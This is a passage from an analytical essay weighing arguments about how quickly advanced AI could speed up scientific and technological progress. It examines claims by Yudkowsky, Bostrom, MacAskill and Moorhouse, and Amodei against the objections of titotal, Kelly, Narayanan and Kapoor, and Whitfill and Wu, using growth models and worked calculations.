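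Yudkowsky's main historical example is general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915, in which mass curves space and time and falling objects follow the straightest paths available. Yudkowsky's *Einstein’s Speed* (2008) argues that Einstein found the theory with almost no new data. He began with the idea that a person in a closed room should be unable to tell whether the room is accelerating or the rest of the universe is. He also knew that the mass that makes an object hard to push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which nobody had explained. His theory had to fit special relativity and conserve energy and momentum. After several years of learning the mathematics, he wrote down the simplest theory that met these conditions. It gave the correct value for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain.

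On this account, most of the evidence Einstein used was the other laws of physics. These laws resemble one another, so someone who understands several can rule out most candidates for the next one.

Yudkowsky also imagines an Earth without this insight. Its physicists keep adding corrections to Newton's theory as telescopes and atomic clocks reveal new discrepancies. Decades later somebody notices that all the corrections follow from one short equation. Everyone then insists that nobody could have found the equation without the clocks and telescopes. This is a good argument against using the historical record to judge how much evidence a discovery required, since a field can use far more data than it needs.

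In a comment under *Einstein's Arrogance*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists think they are right but are wrong, so Einstein may have been lucky. Yudkowsky replied that Einstein was right several times in a row, which is unlikely to happen by chance when there are so many possible theories. Still, he warns that people remember whoever reached the truth first on little evidence, and he asks readers not to forget the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed.

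In *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, Smolin (2015) rejects as a myth the idea that beautiful mathematics led Einstein to the theory. He thinks Einstein followed physical insights, which came from requiring a coherent account of how nature works. This fits Yudkowsky's closed room well enough, but it gives little reason to hope that searching through simple equations will reveal new laws.

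In 1913 Einstein published an earlier version of general relativity with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. He and his friend Michele Besso calculated that under this version Mercury's orbit would drift by only an extra 18 arcseconds a century, but astronomers had observed about 43 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein abandoned that version in 1915, partly because of this mismatch. Yudkowsky is therefore wrong that Einstein used Mercury only at the end.

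The episode nevertheless supports the view that useful evidence is often already on record. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had reported the drift in Mercury's orbit in 1859, so the evidence Einstein needed to check his theory had been in print for decades. Einstein worked on the problem, with interruptions, for about eight years. A mind like his working 1,000 times as fast would have needed about three days, so days are a reasonable estimate for a theory whose evidence already exists.

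### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* also makes the much bolder claim that a Bayesian superintelligence, one that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, would invent general relativity by the time it had seen three webcam frames of a falling apple. Yudkowsky means only that the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps not ranked above Newton's. He adds that the superintelligence might even guess it from the first frame if it also saw how a blade of grass bends.

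The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, wrote a reply in 2023. It addresses a stronger claim, that the superintelligence would assign a high probability to Newton's theory after seeing three frames, and a fairly high probability to general relativity after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal acknowledges that Yudkowsky might only mean that the superintelligence would invent the equations, but sees no use in equations that nobody has a reason to believe.

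titotal accepts that the first few frames would be very informative. From them a superintelligence might work out that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. After that, each frame adds less, because it mostly repeats the ones before. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records nothing useful.

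A second apple would make Newton's theory look worse, because the theory implies that the two apples attract each other, but they would fall side by side with no visible attraction. For apples of 100 grams half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons, which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that distance, because of an error in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a draught-proof enclosure to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, and a webcam would not record such an experiment by chance.

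The frames also fit many other explanations. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship example helps Yudkowsky more than titotal allows, because Einstein started from the resemblance between gravity and acceleration. But the effects of an accelerating spaceship can be explained without curved space. To learn that gravity is more than acceleration, an observer has to see it vary from place to place, and near the ground it weakens by only about three parts in ten million per metre of height.

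The difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions is smaller still. A standard measure of how much relativity matters for gravity at the Earth's surface is

$$\frac{GM}{Rc^2} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ and $R$ are the Earth's mass and radius, and $c$ is the speed of light. The correction is thus of the order of one part in a billion. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen 2.2 centimetres by the third. A correction of this size would shift it by about 15 trillionths of a metre, less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the webcam is too coarse by a factor of more than 60 million.

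Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, shows what follows from this:

$$\frac{P(\text{Einstein} \mid D)}{P(\text{Newton} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{Einstein})}{P(\text{Newton})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{Einstein})}{P(D \mid \text{Newton})}$$

Here $D$ is the three frames. The left side is how strongly the observer should favour Einstein's theory over Newton's after seeing them, and the first fraction on the right is how strongly it did so before. The last fraction compares how well the two theories predict the frames. At webcam resolution they predict them equally well, so this fraction equals 1 and the frames favour neither theory. The observer's preference should therefore depend only on how plausible each theory was before the apple fell.

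One defender of the claim points out under *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that Newton's formula for the force between two masses is also very nearly a prediction of general relativity. People treat Newton's theory as the default because they learn it first and find its mathematics easier. Einstein's equation takes only one short line, and it might be just as simple to a mind as familiar with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry. A commenter at the newsletter Understanding AI adds that Newton's theory is itself strange, because it makes gravity act instantly over any distance.

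titotal answers that anyone who had to program a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant downward pull. The defender replies that this confuses a law that is short to state with one that is cheap to compute. titotal then concedes that general relativity may be the simpler choice for someone who knows everything Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but an observer with three frames knows none of it. The defender, for his part, declines to defend the three-frame claim and says it may be an overstatement.

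Another commenter argues that, under either theory, a full explanation of the frames must also describe a camera, a planet and an apple, which takes far more bits than the laws of physics. A reasoner looking for the shortest total description might therefore accept more complicated laws if they made the scene easier to describe.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is hard to refute, because a mind that considers every short theory will have general relativity somewhere on its list. But an enormous number of other theories on the list would fit the frames equally well. Engineers need general relativity to correct the clocks on navigation satellites, and they couldn't calculate the corrections without knowing which theory to use. titotal agrees that an AI with the results of all past experiments could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did. The apple example is therefore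 a poor test of the broader argument that an AI would make fast progress, because that argument assumes the AI has access to those results.

### The telescoping of the future

Bostrom's argument is about the pace of invention and doesn't depend on extreme efficiency with evidence. He uses the term technological maturity for having nearly all the technological capabilities that are physically possible. Human civilisation might reach it, perhaps after many thousands of years. In a passage that Vikas Shah reproduces on the website Thought Economics, Bostrom says that a superintelligence could develop all these technologies "in short order", because invention would happen on compressed timescales. He calls the result a "telescoping of the future", in which developments that seemed millennia away arrive soon after machine intelligence does.

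This argument's strength is that it does not depend on any particular invention. If people would have found a treatment for ageing in the year 3000, some sequence of steps leads to one, and a faster civilisation could take the same steps sooner.

How much sooner depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting. If a thousand years of research were all thinking, digital researchers at 1,000 times human speed would finish in one year. If just 1% of that time were waiting that nobody could shorten, the work would take about eleven years, ten of them spent waiting. Bostrom's "short order" could mean either one year or eleven, but a superintelligence could finish within months only if it avoided much of the waiting.

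### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees supports the idea that a modest gain in intelligence can have enormous practical effects. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and consists of the same kinds of cells, yet humans have built cities and spacecraft while wild chimpanzees still use sticks and stones. If that difference in brains led to such a large difference in technology, a machine well beyond the human level might develop technology as far ahead of ours as ours is of the chimpanzees'.

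The timing of the technological gap is a problem for this view. Most of the gap opened up in the last 10,000 of our species' roughly 300,000 years, when, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, human brains barely changed. Each generation added to what it had learned from the last, and a modern engineer who grew up alone in a forest, without that inherited knowledge, would not invent metalworking.

Hanson makes a related objection in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their exchanges from 2008 onwards. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, whereas Hanson argues it should have raced ahead of everyone else if a few brilliant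 insights were enough. He doubts that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output makes the competitor more capable, and how far early gains lead to later ones. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers work but didn't improve their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would have a better mind for making the next round of improvements.

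The need to accumulate culture would also slow an AI less than it slowed early humans, because the AI would start with the written record of human knowledge and its copies could pool what they learned. But many of the small insights Hanson describes come from using things. Someone finds that a seal leaks in cold weather or that nurses misread a label, and the next version is better. The written record doesn't contain these facts about a product that doesn't exist yet, so an AI would have to predict them or wait for people to use the product.

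### Whether the evidence already exists

Critics complain that believers in rapid progress assert it more than they argue for it. *Yudkowsky and Soares’ Book Is Empty* makes this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though it grants that the book points to some real achievements, such as predicting protein structures. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the research group Epoch AI calls for estimates of how long an AI would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need, and says that almost nobody is making them. Neither *That Alien Message* nor Bostrom's passage includes such an estimate, so "days to months" is so far an intuition rather than a calculation.

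Protein structure prediction is a good example of how the argument could be right. AlphaFold used a better method to extract information about how proteins fold that biologists had not managed to get from existing data. But it depended on that data, which consisted of well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years.

The view therefore depends most on the premise that people have already recorded much of the evidence that new technologies require. Faster thinking and better use of data cannot make up for evidence that nobody has collected. If two theories of ageing predict the same result for every measurement so far and differ only over how long treated people will live, the last fraction in Bayes' theorem is again 1, and even a perfect reasoner would have to treat some people and wait.

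## The view that a century of progress could fit in a decade

People who expect a compressed century accept that some of the evidence does not exist yet and will take time to gather. They argue that an enormous AI workforce could gather it, and do the rest of research, about ten times as fast as people do now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is one of the two fullest statements of this view and starts from an economic model of how research effort turns into progress. In the other, Amodei, who worked in biology before AI, asks which parts of research would go faster if the researchers were cleverer.

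MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the scale by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, the first test of an atomic bomb would follow in early 1927, and astronauts would walk on the moon in mid-1929. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up progress this much, but unevenly. Mathematics and computer science would speed up more than particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments.

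### How research effort turns into progress

The model allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". People also tend to find the easiest ideas first, so later ones take more effort, which economists call "fishing out". One equation covers both:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

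- $A$ is the level of technology. Economists measure it by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.
- $\dot{A}/A$ is the yearly growth rate of technology.
- $S$ is research effort, counted as the effective number of researchers.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) reflects the loss from working in parallel. If it is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. At 0.75, the value that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, they make it only about 30 times as fast.
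- $\beta$ (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 2.4, each doubling of the level of technology cuts the growth that a given effort produces to about a fifth.
- $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale.

The value of $\beta$ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and three other economists compared research effort with its results. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. Each researcher in 2020 therefore added about a twentieth as much to growth as one in 1930. In the best-known example, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

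Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. If researchers working in parallel lose no efficiency ($\lambda = 1$), $\beta$ has to be 3.1 to explain why this growth did not speed up progress. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, crowding explains part of the decline in research productivity, and $\beta$ falls to 2.4.

With these values, steady growth in effort produces steady progress. Effort that grows 4% a year raises $S^{\lambda}$ by 3% a year. $A^{-\beta}$ falls 2.4 times as fast as technology improves, so it cancels that 3% when technology improves by 1.25% a year. At that rate, technology improves about 3.5-fold over a century. In this model, "a century of progress" means that 3.5-fold improvement, which is an average over the whole economy and doesn't specify any particular invention.

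### How much more effort a compressed century needs

If effort keeps growing at 4% a year, it rises by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, over a century. All of that increase goes into keeping progress steady while ideas get harder to find.

Now suppose the world has to pass through the same levels of technology in ten years. At each level, growth must be ten times as fast as it would have been. Ideas are just as hard to find at a given level whichever route the world takes to it, so the extra speed has to come from $S^{\lambda}$. For $S^{\lambda}$ to be ten times larger, $S$ must be $10^{1/\lambda}$ times larger. By the end of the decade, the total increase in effort is

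$$e^{4} \times 10^{1/\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, this comes to about 550. If it is 0.75, the second factor is 21.5 and the total is about 1,200. $\beta$ drops out because the 55-fold increase already covers the growing difficulty of ideas, and a faster civilisation has to overcome the same difficulty as a slower one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse get about 620 from almost the same calculation. They also assume that effort grows by 40% a year for ten years, but they compound it annually, which gives a 29-fold increase instead of the 55-fold increase from continuous compounding. Elsewhere they use a rounder figure of 1,000, about the increase in effort if it doubles every year for a decade.

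Both calculations assume that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day. If it instead starts from its present level and grows at a constant rate, the total increase needed is about 2,700-fold. The result also depends on the estimate of past growth. A 20-fold rise over 90 years is only about 3.3% a year, and using that rate would halve the 1,200-fold figure. The data therefore support only a range, from several hundred to a few thousand times today's effort.

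### How fast AI research effort could grow

AI might supply that much effort, although people could not, since training a thousand times as many scientists would take more than the world's population. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a system of a given ability falls about tenfold. In late 2022, for example, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04. Multiplying the two yearly rates gives 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort.

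They describe this as 600 times faster than the growth in human effort, because a 2,400% increase is 600 times a 4% increase. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since the model depends on how often effort doubles. At these rates, AI effort doubles about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years, which is still an enormous difference of roughly 80 times.

The decade of rapid progress would begin soon after "parity", the point at which AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two scenarios for the ten years that follow:

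- In the conservative one, shortages of electric power stop training runs from getting any larger, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade.
- In the aggressive one, AI systems improve AI software, which produces better systems that improve it further. Effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold.

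To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the requirement from 1,000 to 10,000 times today's effort. Even the conservative scenario in their table, a ten-million-fold increase, exceeds this by a factor of a thousand. (In one passage they give the low end as ten billion-fold, which contradicts the table but would also be more than enough.) The margin doesn't depend much on their optimism about computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment in hardware stopped growing. Over ten years that is a millionfold, a hundred times the requirement.

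Such huge increases in effort yield much less progress than one might expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the conservative scenario would produce over 300 years' worth of progress in the decade, though solving their equation directly gives about 280. By the end of the decade, the aggressive scenario has ten million times as much effort as the conservative one, but the same equation gives only about 660 years.

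They conclude that a century of progress in a decade, "or far more", is more likely than not once AI reaches parity, even after allowing for experiments and equipment. Later they call it likely, provided that developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. They also think parity is likely within two decades, but someone who doubts that AI will reach parity could still accept the forecast of what would follow.

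One reason to be wary of the equation is that it contains no minimum time for anything. Fitting a century of progress into a single year would take about a 25,000-fold rise in effort, well below what the conservative scenario supplies over ten years. Fitting it into a month would take about a 700,000-fold rise. Taken literally, the model would therefore support something close to the "days to months" view, given enough AI. Anyone who expects a decade needs some further reason why progress would not be faster.

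### Amodei and the returns to intelligence

Amodei offers such a reason in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists speak of the marginal return to labour or land, which is how much output rises when somebody adds a little more of it and leaves everything else the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a task, and how soon? He lists five things that could hold up a very intelligent system:

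- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- A lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much.
- Complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, even an extremely powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
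- Constraints from people, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fear have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws, such as the limit on how densely engineers can pack transistors before they become unreliable.

The first four obstacles can loosen over time. A clever biologist might invent a test on cells that replaces an experiment on live animals, and a clever physicist might help build a larger accelerator sooner. Amodei therefore expects AI to make a limited difference at first and then gradually find ways around the obstacles. He rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little.

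His main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress there. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that if there were many more talented researchers, they could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same people often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many began as small projects that nobody thought promising, so money was not the main constraint. Most do not depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue many at once.

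Amodei also argues that people could have made some of these discoveries much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he says, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. A better reasoner would probably have saved some of those years, but far from all of them. A Japanese team reported the repeated sequences in 1987 without knowing what they did. In 2005 several groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that bacteria used them for defence. That step was mostly reasoning, but it relied on virus sequences that other laboratories had published since 1987. Experiments on yoghurt bacteria confirmed the idea in 2007, and further laboratory work followed before the gene-editing tool of 2012.

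Based on his guess of a tenfold speedup, Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments. Each round of experiments has a delay that nobody can remove, and some knowledge takes several rounds, which sets a minimum time that the growth model leaves out. But he thinks a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years may be possible, since many lines of work could proceed in parallel.

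He applies the same reasoning to clinical trials. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, so it takes thousands of patients to detect a benefit. A treatment with a large effect needs less testing. The COVID vaccines, for example, were approved in nine months. If an excellent drug takes about a year from start to finish, a decade leaves time for several attempts.

Amodei's list of likely results includes preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says he used no rigorous method to make the list. Some of his forecasts exceed what a century of progress at past rates would produce. For example, he notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, and he thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. A century of 2% declines would reduce the death rate by about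 87%, and reaching 95% would take almost 150 years.

The forecast for lifespan rests on a weaker comparison. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". As he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, while the next would have to come from slowing ageing. Past success in preventing early deaths is little evidence about whether ageing can be slowed. He thinks researchers may most need a reliable early measure of ageing, so that they don't have to wait decades to see whether a treatment works.

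### The size of the workforce

The growth model provides a rough check on Amodei's guess of a tenfold speedup. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are about ten million working researchers. The low end of Amodei's description amounts to ten million person-years of thought a year, which would double the world's research effort. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, progress would be only 1.7 times as fast.

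For a tenfold speedup, each of those person-years would have to be worth about 20 years of an average researcher's work. This is conceivable for minds above Nobel level, since in some fields the best researchers produce hundreds of times as much as their peers. If most copies worked on biology, progress there could also speed up more than progress in general. But the low end of Amodei's description supports his forecast only if the quality of the researchers makes a large difference to their output.

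Amodei's later writing describes a larger workforce but does not revise the rate of progress. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the risks of AI, he repeats his definition of powerful AI and asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses who act ten times as fast as everyone else. That is equivalent to about 50 times the world's research workforce, even without counting the geniuses' greater ability, and in the model it would at first make progress about 19 times as fast. Amodei also writes that powerful AI could be one to two years away, partly because AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up the development of its successors.

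In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he gives more weight to the constraints people impose. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello, and AI to the hobbits who try to hurry him. This is consistent with the 2024 essay but suggests that slow institutions worry him more now.

His predicted dates have hardly changed. In 2024 he wrote that all the results on his list might arrive in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came early, or between 2031 and 2036. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports a forecast that most diseases could be cured in five to ten years, which is again 2031 to 2036. In November he told investors "less than a decade", according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

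### If AI is a poor substitute for human researchers

All these calculations measure AI effort in units of human effort, which could hide a problem. The forecast still holds if an AI researcher is merely less productive than a person. Even if each did only a thousandth as much useful work as a human researcher, fivefold annual growth would make up the difference in a little over four years.

Duplicated work could be a bigger obstacle. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so a million of them might pursue much the same ideas, which would make $\lambda$ lower than it is for people. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about 5,500 times today's effort, and if it were 0.25, about 550,000 times. Both are below the ten million times assumed in the conservative scenario, though the second leaves little room for other difficulties.

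MacAskill and Moorhouse think $\lambda$ is more likely to be higher for AI. They cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers to a fall in average ability, because the most able people enter research first. AI copies would not get worse as their numbers grew. But this evidence comes from people, who differ from one another far more than copies of a model do, so it can't establish how much the copies' work would overlap.

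The most serious possibility is that AI cannot do some essential part of the work at all. If people still had to do a tenth of it at their present pace, research could never go more than ten times as fast, a limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require exactly that speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity as the ability to do "almost all" research thinking, so a great deal depends on how much of it AI still could not do.

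### If laboratories and computers do not keep up

Research also needs equipment, materials and people to run experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into thinking, $C$, and physical inputs, $P$:

$$S = C^{0.7} P^{0.3}$$

The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, $C$ has to grow more than $S$ does, so the 1,200-fold increase in research effort requires a 24,000-fold increase in thinking. This is more than the 10,000-fold increase they allow in the main text, but the conservative scenario still provides about 400 times as much as required.

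The formula builds in a generous assumption, however. It implies that enough thought can make up for any shortage of equipment, so a chemist with one test tube could match a large laboratory by thinking hard enough. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma). A more general formula lets it vary:

$$S = \left(0.3\,P^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.7\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

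As $\sigma$ approaches 1, this becomes the formula in the footnote. When $\sigma$ is above 1, thinking easily replaces equipment, but below 1, extra thinking soon becomes almost useless unless the equipment grows too. The next table gives the result when thinking grows by a factor of ten million, as in the conservative scenario, and the physical inputs stay fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort | Enough for a compressed century (about 1,200-fold)? |
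|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 4.9 million-fold | Yes |
| 1 | About 79,000-fold | Yes |
| 0.5 | About 3.3-fold | No |

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, even infinite thought would raise research effort at most 3.3-fold, which would make progress only about two and a half times as fast. Most of the model's other numbers can be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion, but a modest change in $\sigma$ reverses it.

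In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate $\sigma$ for AI research, where the main physical input is computing power for experiments. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, then computing power and researchers can probably replace each other.

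Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58 by this method, which suggests that good researchers could make up for scarce computing power by choosing their experiments better. But AI models have also grown, and researchers may learn little about a large new model from a test on a small, old one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the physical input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

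The data are too weak to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption effectively fixes the number of large experiments for the whole period. The first estimate is fragile too. They report that their checks gave similar results, but the estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated computing prices differently.

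These estimates matter most for the aggressive scenario, which requires AI to improve its own software without waiting for more hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that if $\sigma$ is below 1, this process can take off only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. They think this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the feedback loop only about an even chance, and their conservative scenario doesn't depend on it. But the general problem remains for other sciences, because chemists and biologists need instruments, reagents and living organisms for their experiments, and Whitfill and Wu have no data on how far thought can replace those.

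MacAskill and Moorhouse also report a less favourable version of their model, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. The AI workforce first does the tasks that it can divide among many researchers. Eventually, extra researchers can do almost nothing useful except wait for experiments that must run one after another. In this version, progress depends on the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of speed. Ten million times more effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, compared with almost 180,000 times in the main equation before ideas get harder to find. Trammell's version leaves out that growing difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a compressed century is then no longer clear, especially once they add the difficulty back.

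### Replies about experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless doubt that physical limits would prevent a compressed century. If experiments became the scarce resource, an AI workforce could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best ones and analysing the results. It could also mine old data and use simulations in fields such as materials science. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and move people into running experiments until robots could take over. In the model, $P$ would therefore grow, at a rate that depends on how fast people and machines can build.

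The argument about better experiments is persuasive up to a point. Human scientists run many badly chosen experiments, and a tenfold improvement would leave far more time for waiting than the "days to months" view allows. But better planning helps only while there are poor experiments left to eliminate. Simulations depend on how well their subject has already been measured. This is a particular problem in biology, where Amodei says clean data are always scarce.

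MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that overall progress is an average. They argue that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. They add in a note that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive, which complicates the average. American farming became vastly more productive and now accounts for less than 1% of national output, so further gains there barely raise the average.

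Even if this reply succeeds, it defends the forecast only for technology in general, not for any particular technology. A decade in which software and mathematics advanced rapidly while medicine made no progress could count as a compressed century without producing a treatment for ageing. Amodei's forecast is more useful here because it concerns biology directly, but it depends on his guess that major discoveries would come ten times as often.

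## The view that other things than intelligence set the pace

Amodei guesses that major discoveries would come ten times as often if there were enough talented researchers. Sceptics of rapid progress reply that researchers already have to wait for evidence, equipment, money or permission before they can act on good ideas, so a machine that supplied more good ideas would mostly add to the backlog.

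### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the fallacy that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, he says no mind could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, or get from past fission experiments to working fusion in a day. Experiments produce masses of contradictory data, which require further experiments. Each experiment on living things takes days to years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Particle physicists have to build an enormous machine before they can experiment. Kelly writes that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a collider.

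That last claim goes too far. Einstein explained Le Verrier's figures for Mercury's orbit more than fifty years after they were published, and he needed no new instrument to do it. But Kelly is right about theories whose predictions differ only at energies nobody has reached.

Kelly doesn't think simulation avoids the problem. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. A simulated body that included every molecule of every cell would run more slowly than a living one. Programmers would also have to check the model against real cells, at the cells' own pace.

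The first of these points is less damaging than it sounds, because good simulations leave out details that don't affect the answer. A computer can predict an eclipse a century ahead almost instantly while ignoring what the Moon is made of. In biology, though, researchers often don't know which details they can leave out, and finding out takes experiments.

A 2018 essay, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, extends the argument to factories. A superintelligence might invent much faster ways to build things, but it would have to build the first new machines by the old methods. An advanced factory needs machine tools from an ordinary factory, along with refined materials, land and permits. The essay estimates that this would take many years or even decades.

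A commenter under the essay answers that self-copying machines could start from a tiny amount of material and double every 100 seconds. At that rate, one machine would become a trillion in a little over an hour. Another commenter points out that raw materials would still be scarce. The sea contains about 3 micrograms of uranium per litre, so collecting one tonne would mean processing a third of a cubic kilometre of water. Self-copying machines would address much of the infrastructure problem, but nobody in the exchange shows that they are possible.

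### Invention, application and adoption

Kelly is mainly concerned with research. Narayanan and Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology", also consider what happens after an invention. They distinguish a method's invention, its application in products, and its adoption. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides adoption into an early stage and a later one in which society adapts. His examples come from AI itself.

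| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Some methods improve only with data from real use |
| Application | An AI code editor | A capable model is not yet a useful or reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | People have to learn new tools and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each user | Organisations and laws have to change |

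Self-driving cars show how the outside world can slow even the first two stages. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers have to wait for a car to encounter the failures it can learn from, and how people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, AI in general can progress no faster than the deployment cycle if each version learns from field trials of the previous one. But a more general learner might need much less of this data. People learn to drive in perhaps fifty hours, so the vast mileage present systems need reflects how they learn.

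People can be slow to adopt a product even when trying it costs them nothing extra. Narayanan and Kapoor report in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after their release. Changes that require many parties to agree can take far longer. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

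Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but large productivity gains came to American factories only in the 1920s. Many owners had simply replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, each driving its own machine.

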